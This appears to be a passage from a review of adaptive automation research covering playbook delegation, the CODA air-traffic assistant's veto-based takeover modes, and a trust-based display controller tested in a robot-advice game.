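In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed reducing this burden by letting operators delegate to automation as they would to a trained team. In team sports, a short call can start a complicated play because the players have learned it beforehand. A drone operator might call a play for searching an area, and the automation would work out the routes. The operator could leave the details to the system or specify some of them, such as which drone to use or where not to fly. Much of the work of deciding who does what would then happen before the emergency.

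Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested this approach in 2005 with people who supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Participants could call plays, direct robots individually, or do both. Missions were generally faster and more successful when people had both options than when they had only one, although the flexibility could add to their workload. Plays suit a game well because it has clear rules and a limited set of moves. In a control room, an unusual fault may fit none of the prepared plays, or may seem to fit one closely enough that an operator uses it by mistake.

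Miller and Parasuraman described a three-way trade-off in which adding automation can make the whole system more capable, but gives the operator either more to manage or more behaviour that is hard to predict. Forced handovers keep the management work low but leave some behaviour unpredictable, while adaptable automation is more predictable but takes more work to manage. Plays can ease the trade-off because operators learn in advance what each one does, but this training takes time.

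CODA combines elements of these approaches in three modes that controllers would learn beforehand:

- In Manual, the controller keeps all the tasks while the assistant monitors and informs.
- In Proactive-Light, the assistant recommends taking over a task and waits for approval.
- In Proactive-Strong, the assistant starts taking over a task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto it and can take it back.

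A busy controller has less to do with a veto than with an approval, because the help goes ahead unless the controller objects. But a controller who overlooks the notification has not agreed to the help. Veyrié and colleagues limit the possible harm by restricting the assistant to support tasks, such as a routine change of transponder code. The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and the assistant may not take over tasks for aircraft in a suspected conflict. The assistant may help with a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, for example, but not with the same change to keep two aircraft apart.

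Veyrié and colleagues refined these rules in workshops with expert controllers. Their paper describes the design but does not measure its effect on performance, so researchers still need to test whether controllers notice the notifications under heavy traffic. Such a test should include some unsuitable takeovers and count how many the controllers veto in time.

### Adjusting the display to estimated trust

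An adaptive system can also change how much it explains while keeping the division of work the same. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, tested this in an online game where people searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen. A simulated robot recommended light or heavy armour and was right 70% of the time. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen while wearing light armour added 20 seconds. The robot gave one of three levels of explanation: its report and recommendation alone, those plus a danger reading, or all of these plus seven thermal images.

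Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to build a model in which trust and workload could each be high or low. The model estimated trust from whether people followed the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to answer. After each answer it updated the probability of each state, and a control policy chose the display expected to give the highest

total reward = ζ × (reward for good decisions) + (1 − ζ) × (reward for speed).

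The weight ζ sets how much decisions matter compared with speed. At 0.50 the policy never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. At 0.91 and 0.95 it showed them when trust was probably very high, so that people would check the evidence before following the robot.

In tests with another 197 people, always showing the images gave the best decisions but slow answers. All three adaptive policies fell between the fixed high and low levels of transparency in both decision quality and speed. The policy with a weight of 0.91 produced better decisions but slower answers than a fixed medium level. Designers can therefore use the weight to choose a compromise between decision quality and speed. To show that estimating trust helps, researchers would also need to give people the same mix of displays at random times, much as Bailey and colleagues did with their schedules of switches.

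The model's idea of trust is also narrow. People in its high-trust state followed the robot 98% of the time and those in its low-trust state rejected the advice more than 99% of the time, so the estimate reveals little beyond whether they tend to agree. People can have other reasons to disagree. If the robot recommended light armour, following it cost an average of

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds,

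while heavy armour always cost 7. Someone who knew how reliable the robot was, and had no other evidence, should have rejected every recommendation of light armour. The model would have counted this sensible choice as a sign of low trust.

The policies sometimes changed the display rapidly from one building to the next, and Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not account for the effect of these changes. In a control room, rapid changes could leave an operator searching for information that was on the screen a moment earlier.
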